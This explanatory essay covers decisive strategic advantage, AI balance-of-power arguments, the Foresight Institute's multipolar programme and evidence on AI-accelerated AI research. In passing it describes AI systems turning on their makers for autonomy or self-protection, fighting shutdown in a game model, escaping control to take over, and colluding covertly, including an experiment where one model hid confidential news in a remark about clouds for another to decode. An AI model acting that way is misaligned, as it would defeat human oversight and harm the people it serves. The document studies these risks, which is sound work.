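# Decisive strategic advantage and the balance of power among AI agents

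## What would it mean for one AI agent to escape the balance of power?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen once machines outthink people, and the term is now common in writing on AI policy. Such a lead is a particular problem for plans that rely on many AI agents holding one another in check, such as the Foresight Institute's programme of voluntary cooperation. An agent here is an AI system, or a person, firm or state using one, that pursues goals and can act on others.

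Suppose ten AI agents of equal strength trade under agreed rules. No agent may enter another's computers or take its property without consent. These limits are negotiated boundaries. Any nine agents can punish the tenth by refusing to trade with it or shutting down its machines, so an agent rarely gains by cheating. This is a balance of power, because no agent can defeat the coalition that would form against it.

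Suppose one of the ten agents grows faster than the rest. If strength simply adds up, it must grow ninefold relative to the others to match all nine together. This takes about 23 years if it gains 10 per cent on them each year, but only a little over three months if it doubles relative to them every month. After that, the nine can no longer enforce the rules, even if they still want to.

### Having the advantage, using it and founding a singleton

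Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whether the leading AI project gains one depends partly on how far ahead it is and how long takeoff lasts, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In Bostrom's historical examples, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size may not matter much if takeoff lasts a decade, because rivals would be going through it at the same time. If takeoff lasts weeks, the leader may finish before the runner-up has properly begun.

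The holder of such an advantage could use it to found a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. Examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a machine that guaranteed security but otherwise left daily life alone. Bostrom extends the term to a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another, and in that broad sense a perfectly enforced system of boundaries might also be a singleton. The threat to the ten traders is a singleton in the narrower and more usual sense, a single agency that no rival can challenge. A world with one dominant power is unipolar, and a world with several powers that can resist one another is multipolar.

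An agent can also have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. For some years after the Second World War, only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. Eisenhower objected: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." It is hard to say whether such a war would have won the United States control of the world. One member of Grace's reading group thought it might have. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and could have survived the loss of a few cities. The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body. According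 to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet bloc would be outvoted.

Bostrom expects an AI to be less restrained than a human group in the same position, partly because people dislike large gambles. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that pays double, since a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. If satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, keeping a fortune of 1 is worth 1, while the toss is worth ½ × √2, or about 0.71. An agent whose satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources values the toss at ½ × 2 = 1, the same as keeping what it has, and will gamble as soon as the odds are slightly better than even. An AI would not necessarily want resources in this unlimited way, and Bostrom's claim is only about what is more likely.

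Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a decisive advantage only if it could stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own and would plausibly have the political will to do so. A plague that spared a chosen few might then count as decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition makes sense for someone forecasting attacks, but it doesn't capture the position of the ten traders, who live beside an agent that could override the rules and so far has not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) separates ability from willingness. It defines the advantage as an ability and calls the use of that ability to destroy another country's sovereignty "trampling".

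A smaller lead can break boundaries too. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, and points out that an AI might turn on its makers merely to gain autonomy or to protect itself from stronger AIs. Domination requires more than the power to destroy, and may require being safe from every present and future attack, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. The tenth trader only has to beat the other nine, or make punishing it more harmful to them than they will accept, and it can do so without the power to destroy or safety from every attack.

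### What keeps rivals in check

An enforcement mechanism is anything that prevents or deters actors from breaking a boundary, such as secure software, police, sanctions or retaliation. How well it works depends in part on the offense–defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on the scholar Rebecca Slayton, ties this balance in cyberspace to the cost of building and managing capable organisations, which differs between actors. This departs from the common assumption that attackers have the upper hand because they need only one way in. If AI cuts attackers' costs faster than defenders', the balance shifts in the attackers' favour.

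Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening to punish it, and the threat can work even when the party making it would lose the war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might defeat China in an all-out war but would not risk a major American city to do so. Deterrence of this kind requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. According to Pimpale, an aggressor can escape deterrence by killing the leaders who would order the retaliation, by destroying the weapons first, or by building shelters and missile defences that make the retaliation bearable.

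When a first strike might succeed, fear of being attacked or overtaken can give each side a reason to attack first, a problem called first-strike instability. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which human authorities either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. While the AI's net incentive to seize control is negative, two outcomes are stable: both sides hold back, or each attacks because it expects the other to. Once that incentive reaches zero, only mutual attack is stable. The payoffs are assumptions, so the model illustrates a mechanism but does not show how often it would occur.

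### The argument in four premises

The worry about the tenth agent comes down to four claims.

1. Boundaries among agents with different goals hold because something prevents or punishes breaches.
2. Prevention and punishment need defences that the agent cannot breach, or a coalition that it cannot defeat.
3. One agent may outgrow both.
4. Such an agent would then keep the boundaries only if it chose to.

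Claim 4 more or less follows from the other three, though it leaves open what the agent would choose.

Evidence on claim 1 comes from how states treat weaker neighbours, how firms act where courts are weak, and what AI agents do in experiments when they can gain by cheating. The claim is too strong for boundaries that nobody gains by breaking. One experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) paired a language model trained on American driving rules with one trained on Indian rules. They failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Those agents needed a shared convention, and punishment would have added little. Claim 1 is about mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' goals only partly overlap and someone gains from a breach.

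Claim 2 is a question for engineers and military historians, and the relevant evidence includes break-ins, proofs about software, weapons tests and the record of past coalitions. As worded, the claim overlooks deterrence, since a coalition that would lose may still be safe if it can hurt the winner badly enough. "Cannot defeat" has to mean "cannot defeat without suffering more harm than it is willing to accept". Patell and Guest likewise write that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, and they consider the technical conditions for that demanding.

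Claim 3 depends on growth rates and technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's inventions by sale, publication, copying or theft. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from leads that reinforce themselves. Being ahead today is weak evidence for the claim, because only a lead that keeps widening would carry one trader past the other nine. In a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could manage it, because new technologies usually spread. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which Christiano called conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump, so the objection weakens as budgets grow.

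Evidence on claim 4 is about motives. It includes tests of what AI systems actually pursue and the record of powerful parties who kept promises that nobody could enforce. This is the hardest kind of evidence to get. As Patell and Guest observe, states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings. This works only if the others will have later chances to respond, and a good record under those conditions may not predict conduct once the others can no longer respond. The strongest agent might also respect a boundary without any goodwill, because it could still profit from trade.

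### An AI, a company or a state

The dominant agent could be an AI acting for itself, a company using AI, or a state using AI. Much of the disagreement depends on which one people have in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to build superintelligence overpowers everyone else, and an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of the superintelligence. The two doctrines are largely the same on how fast and how far AI will develop, but differ on whether the operator can keep control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might itself end up at the top.

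A state could win the AI race and still not be the agent that holds the advantage. According to Katzke and Futerman, the state must first avoid war with its rivals, then keep control of the AI, then survive the concentration of power in the hands of whoever runs the system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines that last danger, in which a few people inside a leading project gain exclusive use of its AI's abilities, or build secret loyalties into systems that the military later adopts.

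To escape the balance of power for itself, an AI has to act as a single agent. Grace points out that copies of one model might together outproduce humanity and still have no joint advantage, because different customers control different copies.

A company faces a difficulty that a state does not, because it sits on some state's territory. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize the assets of others. That assumes the state would still be stronger. Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* finds no settled balance between AI firms and the American government, and cites the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. A company may also give less warning than a state. A government can gain leverage by announcing a new weapon, whereas in Pimpale's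 example, an AI company's drone swarm is useful only while the government does not know about it.

Most of the literature is about states. Even AI companies write about the balance of power "among nations", as in OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Findings about states should also apply to AI agents if they depend only on relative strength and how fast it changes. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes this approach with the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, war destroys resources, so some peaceful split is always better for both sides. They fight anyway when they disagree about who would win, or when one of them cannot be trusted to keep the deal. Both problems look worse with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and may increase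 suddenly.

Findings that depend on states having populations and territory transfer less well to AI agents. States have limited their wars by sparing civilians and cities and by respecting borders. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, which leaves little for the two sides to spare in return. Threats against a population may not work for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, and an AI that can do so may have nothing comparable to lose.

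The bargaining model also implies that as the power gap widens, the stronger party can demand more of the pot. A party that would win the whole pot with probability p, at a cost c, expects p − c from fighting and will accept any share above that. Between equals with p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, each side accepts anything over 0.4, so both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to war. A leader with p = 0.99 and c = 0.01 accepts only shares above 0.98, so peace is still possible, but almost everything goes to the leader. If both sides foresee this shift, an even split agreed today is not credible because the growing party cannot bind itself to it. This commitment problem gives the other side a reason to fight before the gap widens. Goldstein restricts the analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because strategic models of conflict do not apply when power is extremely unequal, as when people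 step on ant-hills.

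## What does the Foresight programme assume about power among agents?

The Foresight Institute funds research on AI, nanotechnology and neuroscience. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, its overview of grants for 2026, warns of two dangers: AI that could destroy civilization, and the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in a few places. Three people close to the institute wrote *Gaming the Future*, a book on how to avoid both: Allison Duettmann, its chief executive; Christine Peterson, who co-founded it; and Mark Miller, a computer scientist who works on secure programming languages. They argue against building one powerful AI with the right values and letting it run the world. They would rather extend to AIs the arrangements through which people already cooperate, such as property, prices and contracts.

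The book proposes what it calls voluntary cooperation, in which each party is free to refuse an interaction. People mostly agree to things they expect to gain from, so voluntary deals tend to leave someone better off and nobody worse off. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), a simplified version of the book, treats this as a rule of thumb. That seems right, since two parties can agree on a deal that harms a third. People also have to negotiate what counts as voluntary. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the book's last chapter, treats rights over one's own body as settled but leaves open who will own resources in space.

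### From software requests to AIs that check one another

The argument in *Welcome New Players*, Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, starts from the way programmers build software. A large program consists of many small, specialized parts that make requests of one another. A database can ask a sorting routine to put a list in order without knowing how the sorting works. People do the same when they hire a courier. The chapter describes civilization as a network of such requests and regards it as a superintelligence already, because it solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. AIs could join this network as further specialists.

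Every request carries some risk. *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, a chapter on computer security, compares two ways of sending a parcel. A customer can hand the parcel to the courier, or can give the courier a key to the house and trust them to take nothing else. Most software today works the second way. A sorting routine, for example, runs with all of its user's permissions and could delete every file. The chapter argues for giving each program only the access its task requires.

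They find the same principle in the US Constitution, which gave each official the least power that the job required and set the branches of government against one another. This made government slower, which the authors count as a benefit because the founders cared more about preventing tyranny than about designing the best possible state. By analogy, it may be more realistic to give AIs limited powers and conflicting aims than to build one AI that reliably wants the right things. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, similarly suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, as institutions already do with one another.

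The analogy is weak in one respect: an AI might run a million copies of itself and, within a few years, become a thousand times more intelligent than the agents meant to check it. No president can do either, so checks among AIs would have to survive a kind of growth that the founders never faced.

AIs would have an advantage over human officials because they could read each other's code. Alice could program her agent to release her half of a project as soon as Bob's half arrives, and Bob could check this before sending anything. But agents that can make such binding promises could also use them to combine against people, and a balance of power among AIs is of little use if the AIs that should be checking one another are on the same side. They may also be able to combine in secret. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, a model held bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed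 to reveal. It wrote a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second model worked out the news from the remark and changed its investment advice.

The Foresight Institute is still funding this line of work. In *Coordination and accountability*, a call for proposals that closed on 31 October 2026, it seeks ways to coordinate AIs without giving all the power to one model, lab or government. It favours agents that monitor one another, but warns that tools for cooperation also make collusion easier. It also suggests that agents agree on which boundaries to respect rather than try to combine everyone's preferences. Such boundaries could serve as Schelling points, which are outcomes people settle on because each expects the others to. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the clock.

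### The case against a single ruler

An AI that ran the world would need values, and people have long disagreed about them. The authors doubt that anyone can settle the disagreement in time, or that the answer would suit minds very different from human ones. They also expect an AI's goals to change. Evolution favoured parents who looked after their children because this spread their genes, but parents now care about their children for the children's own sake. An AI might likewise come to care about things that were once only means to an end, and it is hard to predict which.

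A single ruler's power would also be worth fighting over. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* argues that the more power a position carries, the harder people will compete for it, and the less likely the winner is to have good intentions. Even good people at the top would be targets for extortion. It gives the example of Google, whose employees took "Don't be evil" seriously but gathered so much private information in one place that a foreign state hacked the company and the American government demanded its customers' data.

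When one of many powers destroys itself, the others can take its place and its resources, but nobody is left to take over from a single ruler that fails. The economist Robin Hanson warns that a world government that destroys itself could destroy civilization too. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post by a member of the Foresight Institute, adds that one organisation will test its AI less thoroughly than a whole ecosystem would, so a deceptive AI is more likely to fool the organisation.

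Trying to create such a ruler could also provoke a first strike, and several states have nuclear weapons. The danger exists even if the AI is impossible to build, as long as rivals believe it could be built.

These arguments are stronger against choosing a single ruler than against ending up with one. An agent could outgrow the rest by its own efforts even if all the others thought this a bad idea. Any agent that seems about to pull ahead risks provoking an attack, even if it has kept to the Foresight rules so far. By the programme's own account, AI "risks winner-take-all scenarios", so the proposal depends on what would prevent them.

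### Five assumptions

The proposal needs at least these five assumptions about power:

1. Each agent is small compared with all the others together.
2. The others can gather enough force to stop an agent that breaks the rules.
3. Computer security can hold no matter how intelligent the attacker is.
4. A single all-purpose AI is worth little compared with an ecosystem of specialists.
5. The world can reach this state without anyone attacking first.

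Assumptions 1, 2 and 5 are conditions the programme needs to succeed, and the authors do not claim that they will come about by themselves. Assumption 4 is mainly a prediction about economics, although the authors hope to help it come true. Assumption 3 is partly a prediction that engineers can build such security and partly a condition that people install it.

### Small agents and strong coalitions

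A small agent gets most of what it wants by dealing with others, so it gains from rules that make those dealings safe. The Foresight Institute concedes that this changes if one agent grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is. At that point "the Schelling Point of voluntarism can be destroyed".

That point comes well before the agent can defeat everyone. In the example of the ten equal traders, if strength adds up, a coalition of nine could at first lose seven members and still outmatch the tenth trader. Once that trader is six times as strong, the coalition can afford to lose only two. Each member then has more reason to doubt that enough of the others will join in. If traders keep a rule because they expect the others to enforce it, the rule may collapse while the coalition is still stronger.

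According to Foresight Institute's *Local Compute*, another call for proposals from 2026, five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. On average, each has about 14 per cent, or a sixth as much as the rest of the world combined. Together, the five hold almost two and a half times as much as everyone else. The figure is only a rough guide to strength, since these companies rent out much of their computing power. In response, Foresight funds clusters of computers that individuals and communities can own. This may protect their access to AI, but typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 are unlikely to reduce the five companies' share by much.

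Being small doesn't stop an agent from breaking the rules, so the others need a way to respond. The programme proposes active shields, systems of sensors and machines that detect attacks and stop them automatically. Many parties would own the parts and watch one another. The Foresight Institute requires that the other parts together always be strong enough to stop any one part that turns against them. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann accept in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that a complete shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". The programme therefore puts one power above all the others. The shield differs from a world government in that no single party controls it, but that safeguard disappears if one agent gains influence over most of the parts. The Foresight Institute also worries that building such a shield could amount to a permanent military takeover.

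The other agents also have to notice the breach. They can see a machine attack someone, but a monitor that secretly passes on private data is much harder to notice. Then they have to take the right side. A reader's comment under *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that people might matter even among AIs that they could never defeat, by tipping a conflict between two of them. A human contribution of 10 can decide a conflict between AIs with strengths of 100 and 95, but not one between AIs with strengths of 100 and 50.

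### Software that a cleverer attacker cannot break

The authors want "computer security that is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". Any physical wall can be broken, but a software boundary can be perfect in principle, because a mathematical proof can cover everything a program could do. If the proof is right, even a cleverer attacker has no flaw to find. The authors' main example is seL4, a small operating-system core with such a proof. This assumption could be the most useful to the programme, since it is the only one that might hold however large the gap in ability becomes.

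*Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense* acknowledges that the proof assumes the chips work as designed, and that a manufacturer or spy agency may have built in a back door. Fraudsters can still trick people into misusing their access. The world also runs on older, insecure software worth trillions of dollars. A small company has little reason to pay for better security while attackers prefer bigger targets, and once it is big, it can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. The paper describes the expectation that governments and industry will rebuild everything as wishful, and predicts cheap patches "until disaster hits".

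Their alternative is to grow secure systems alongside the old ones until the new systems replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They see a start in cryptocurrency, where theft soon eliminates weak software. This approach could work, but it takes time and would protect only what software controls. They treat cybersecurity as the main concern only while an AI has no machines for acting on the physical world.

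### Specialists and all-purpose AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Foresight programme aims to "keep the instrumental value of an AGI singleton with universal capabilities low" compared with an ecosystem of specialist AIs. If an AGI offers little that specialist AIs do not, fewer people will take great risks to build one.

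This idea draws on Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a collection of services and objects to picturing it as a single mind that pursues goals. Each service performs a particular task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Services can also perform the task of developing new services. Together they could come to cover everything that people do, although no single system does everything. In the talk *Reframing superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler expected AI agents to exist in such a world as useful products of the technology, but not as its centre.

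One problem with the prediction is that a company may gain more from an AI that is worth less to the world. Suppose that an ecosystem of specialists produces 100 units of wealth a year, and one company collects 5 of them. An all-purpose AI that seized control might produce only 40, but the company that owned it would keep all 40, eight times as much as before. The prediction therefore also requires that attempts to seize control are likely to fail, which depends on the assumptions about force and security.

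Developments since 2019 only partly fit Drexler's model. The Foresight Institute describes the frontier of AI in 2026 as many agents working together across systems, which is closer to that model than a single mind would be. But *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also points to systems that combine increasingly general abilities with the power to act, which its author thinks brings the world a step closer to a singleton.

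### Getting there without a first strike

A finished shield might prevent wars, but the first country to switch one on would gain an advantage over everyone without one, so its rivals might attack to stop it. Advance planning makes this worse because engineers can simulate some machines long before anyone can build them, and each side can see what is coming. The Foresight Institute recommends open designs and simultaneous deployment by all parties. The authors write that they "have no simple answer" to the danger that one side deploys early.

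The authors also expect that the United States and China, as the strongest states, would have to surrender considerable military power for the world to become balanced. A state that could install a monitoring system with privacy safeguards could just as easily install one without them. The US National Security Agency faced a similar choice after William Binney, a senior official there, built a prototype called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

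### What could tip the outcome

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists factors that could make one power or several more likely. Its author calls the list speculative and incomplete.

| Factor | Towards several powers | Towards one power |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | Export controls and foreign innovation split AI into separate national efforts | A government suddenly nationalises its country's leading labs |
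| Open models | Each release helps others to build more | Open models have little effect at the frontier, or mainly help the United States |
| Computing power | Efficient models run on small local devices | Training at large scale favours central facilities |
| Automated AI research | Specialised systems work together | General systems become aware of their own situation |
| Economy of AI agents | Many independent agents trade | A few agents collude and outcompete the rest |
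| Emulated human brains | Diverse minds form a network | Emulations merge into large "hiveminds" |
| Time until AGI | Small actors have time to catch up | The leader finishes before they can |

The author considers the time until AGI critical. That is awkward for the programme, because the post opens with forecasts of something close to AGI within two to five years. The factors can also interact. The post cites a projected 30 per cent chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and the author asks whether an obvious American lead in AI might set off a war with China.

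### Leaving the balance to later minds

The authors do not promise that a balance of power would last. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, dozens of military powers held one another in check for a long time, but the balance eventually collapsed. The authors want to preserve a world of many powers until more intelligent successors, human or artificial, can take over the work of keeping it balanced. They compare this to the US Constitution, which the founders meant as a starting point for others to build on.

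Those successors would need a reason to keep the arrangement they inherit. The Foresight Institute says that using it must have a higher expected value for them than trying to overthrow it. An agent keeps the arrangement if K > pW + (1 − p)L, where K is what the arrangement is worth to the agent, W and L are what it would get from winning or losing a revolt, and p is its chance of winning. With K = 10, W = 100 and L = 0, the agent keeps the arrangement as long as its chance of winning is below one in ten. Richer cooperation raises K, while small agents and good defences lower p. For an agent that is certain to win, the condition becomes K > W, so the agent must value the shared arrangement more than whatever it could take by force.

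## Could one AI system's capability run away from the others?

The Foresight proposal depends on each agent staying small compared with all the others combined. An AI developer might outgrow that limit if its AI did AI research, since each improvement would help produce the next. But the other developers have AI too, and they can copy some of what the leader does. The leader leaves them behind only if each improvement contributes enough to the next and it can keep enough of its improvements to itself.

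### How AI research can feed on itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point. A weaker form is already happening. AI writes code and helps with experiments, which helps researchers find better training methods sooner, and those methods produce more capable AI.

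Software efficiency doubles when better methods let developers train an equally capable model with half as much computing power. Suppose AIs do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. A developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles software efficiency.

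Here, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In this example, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. If r = 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes eight and a half months. The one after that takes six. If r = 1, the work also doubles each time, so every doubling takes a year. If r = ½, the work quadruples each time, so the doublings take one year, then two, then four.

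Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that r is about 1, which is on the boundary. They base this on software efficiency having roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and computing power used to improve it.

Human researchers and experiments still matter, so doubling the efficiency of the software does not double the research. The economists estimate how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Software that is 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also make research about 2.7 times as productive, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been around 9 per cent per point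 since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 6.5 points make research only about 1.8 times as productive, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

This result is sensitive to r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate the economists cite suggests, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists call their calibration very rough and think the 9 per cent figure has been rising.

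### Experiments need chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a company gains many more AI researchers without many more chips, the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

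How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by finding smaller tests that answer the same question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Both also worked on the 2026 paper, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

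Progress can also stall at whatever part of the work AI does not improve. Suppose that training a model takes 100 hours, 50 for a step that AI can speed up and 50 for a step that it cannot. Even if AI makes the first step instant, training still takes 50 hours, so it is only twice as fast. AI might also get much better at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at everything else. A developer could then have a huge lead in AI research but a modest one in the skills that win conflicts.

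An acceleration could plausibly fizzle out in any of these ways. In a summary for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader down, but it might also protect its lead, because a rival can steal ideas but has to build its own data centres. If chips are what limits research, the five companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power are hard to catch, even for a rival that knows all their methods. But none of the five would easily pull ahead of the other four, which also have plenty of chips.

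### What has happened at Anthropic

The best evidence of the loop operating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively guess that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

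If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) bases this on how models improve, which is through better software and more computing power. If only software progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling total progress takes 4 to 9 times the labour, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easier ideas are already used up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

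Others get very different numbers from the same kind of reasoning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked 5 times as fast. An earlier estimate from Anthropic implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. The shortage of chips slows progress only mildly if the true figure is 5, but severely if it is 40.

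A doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, because AI's help could have raised the speed once, after which progress continues at the new speed or slows as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's supply of chips has also changed. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra points out that if the speed-up compounds, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

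### Sudden and local, or gradual and shared

The idea of a runaway AI is much older than this evidence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended this to a scenario in which one project's AI improves itself so quickly that nobody else can respond. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, instead expected progress to come from many small innovations, spread across many firms that trade with and copy one another. Paul Christiano also expected a continuous takeoff, with AI transforming the economy before any system became overwhelmingly powerful.

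So far, several companies have made progress in many steps, much as Hanson and Christiano expected. But AI plays a growing role in those companies' research, which is the mechanism Yudkowsky worried about, so gradual progress so far does not rule out one system later running away from the others.

### A thirty-year lead in a faster world

Even a gradual takeoff might produce one winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers Christiano's suggestion that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

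In the industrial era, thirty years of technology made an enormous difference in war. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo estimates that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. Nobody conquered the world this way because the leading powers were never thirty years ahead of one another. But if progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years would give the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough. Technology companies often lead their rivals by more than that.

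This comparison is loose. A German army that landed in 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because it would have left behind the economy that made them. A company also starts out much smaller than a great power, so it might need a longer lead to achieve the same thing.

The argument also depends on the leader keeping its lead for a few years. In Kokotajlo's model, each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and can use its own secrets plus everything that others have published. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, and can widen its lead over each rival even though the rest of the world together discovers far more. This partly answers Christiano's doubt that a small group could outproduce everyone else, because the leader builds on everyone else's published work.

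Secrets tend to leak, as Britain found when it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo thinks a single laboratory can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can, and that spying will not speed up 10 or 100 times along with research, because it depends on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Keeping inventions off the market also costs money, but investors or a government might pay for that. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

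### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that the original post confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time that the rival needs to catch up. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and the field finds 100 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If the field finds 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of about five weeks. Today's one-year lead will therefore shrink as the field speeds up, unless the leader adds to its secrets fast enough.

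The review compares projects that rely only on their own discoveries to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 per cent from public research, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars along. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

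The share of progress a leader must make itself to keep its lead depends on how quickly the field speeds up. Suppose the field's pace rises steadily from 100 ideas a year to 1,000 over five and a half years, and the field finds about 3,000 ideas in that time. A leader that starts a year ahead, with 100 secret ideas, needs 1,000 at the end to remain a year ahead. It must therefore find 900 of the 3,000 itself, or 30 per cent, and keep them secret. If it manages only 10 per cent, it ends up with 400 secret ideas and a lead of just under five months. In a quicker takeoff, where the pace rises by the same amount in two years, the field finds only about 1,100 ideas, and the leader needs more than 80 per cent of them.

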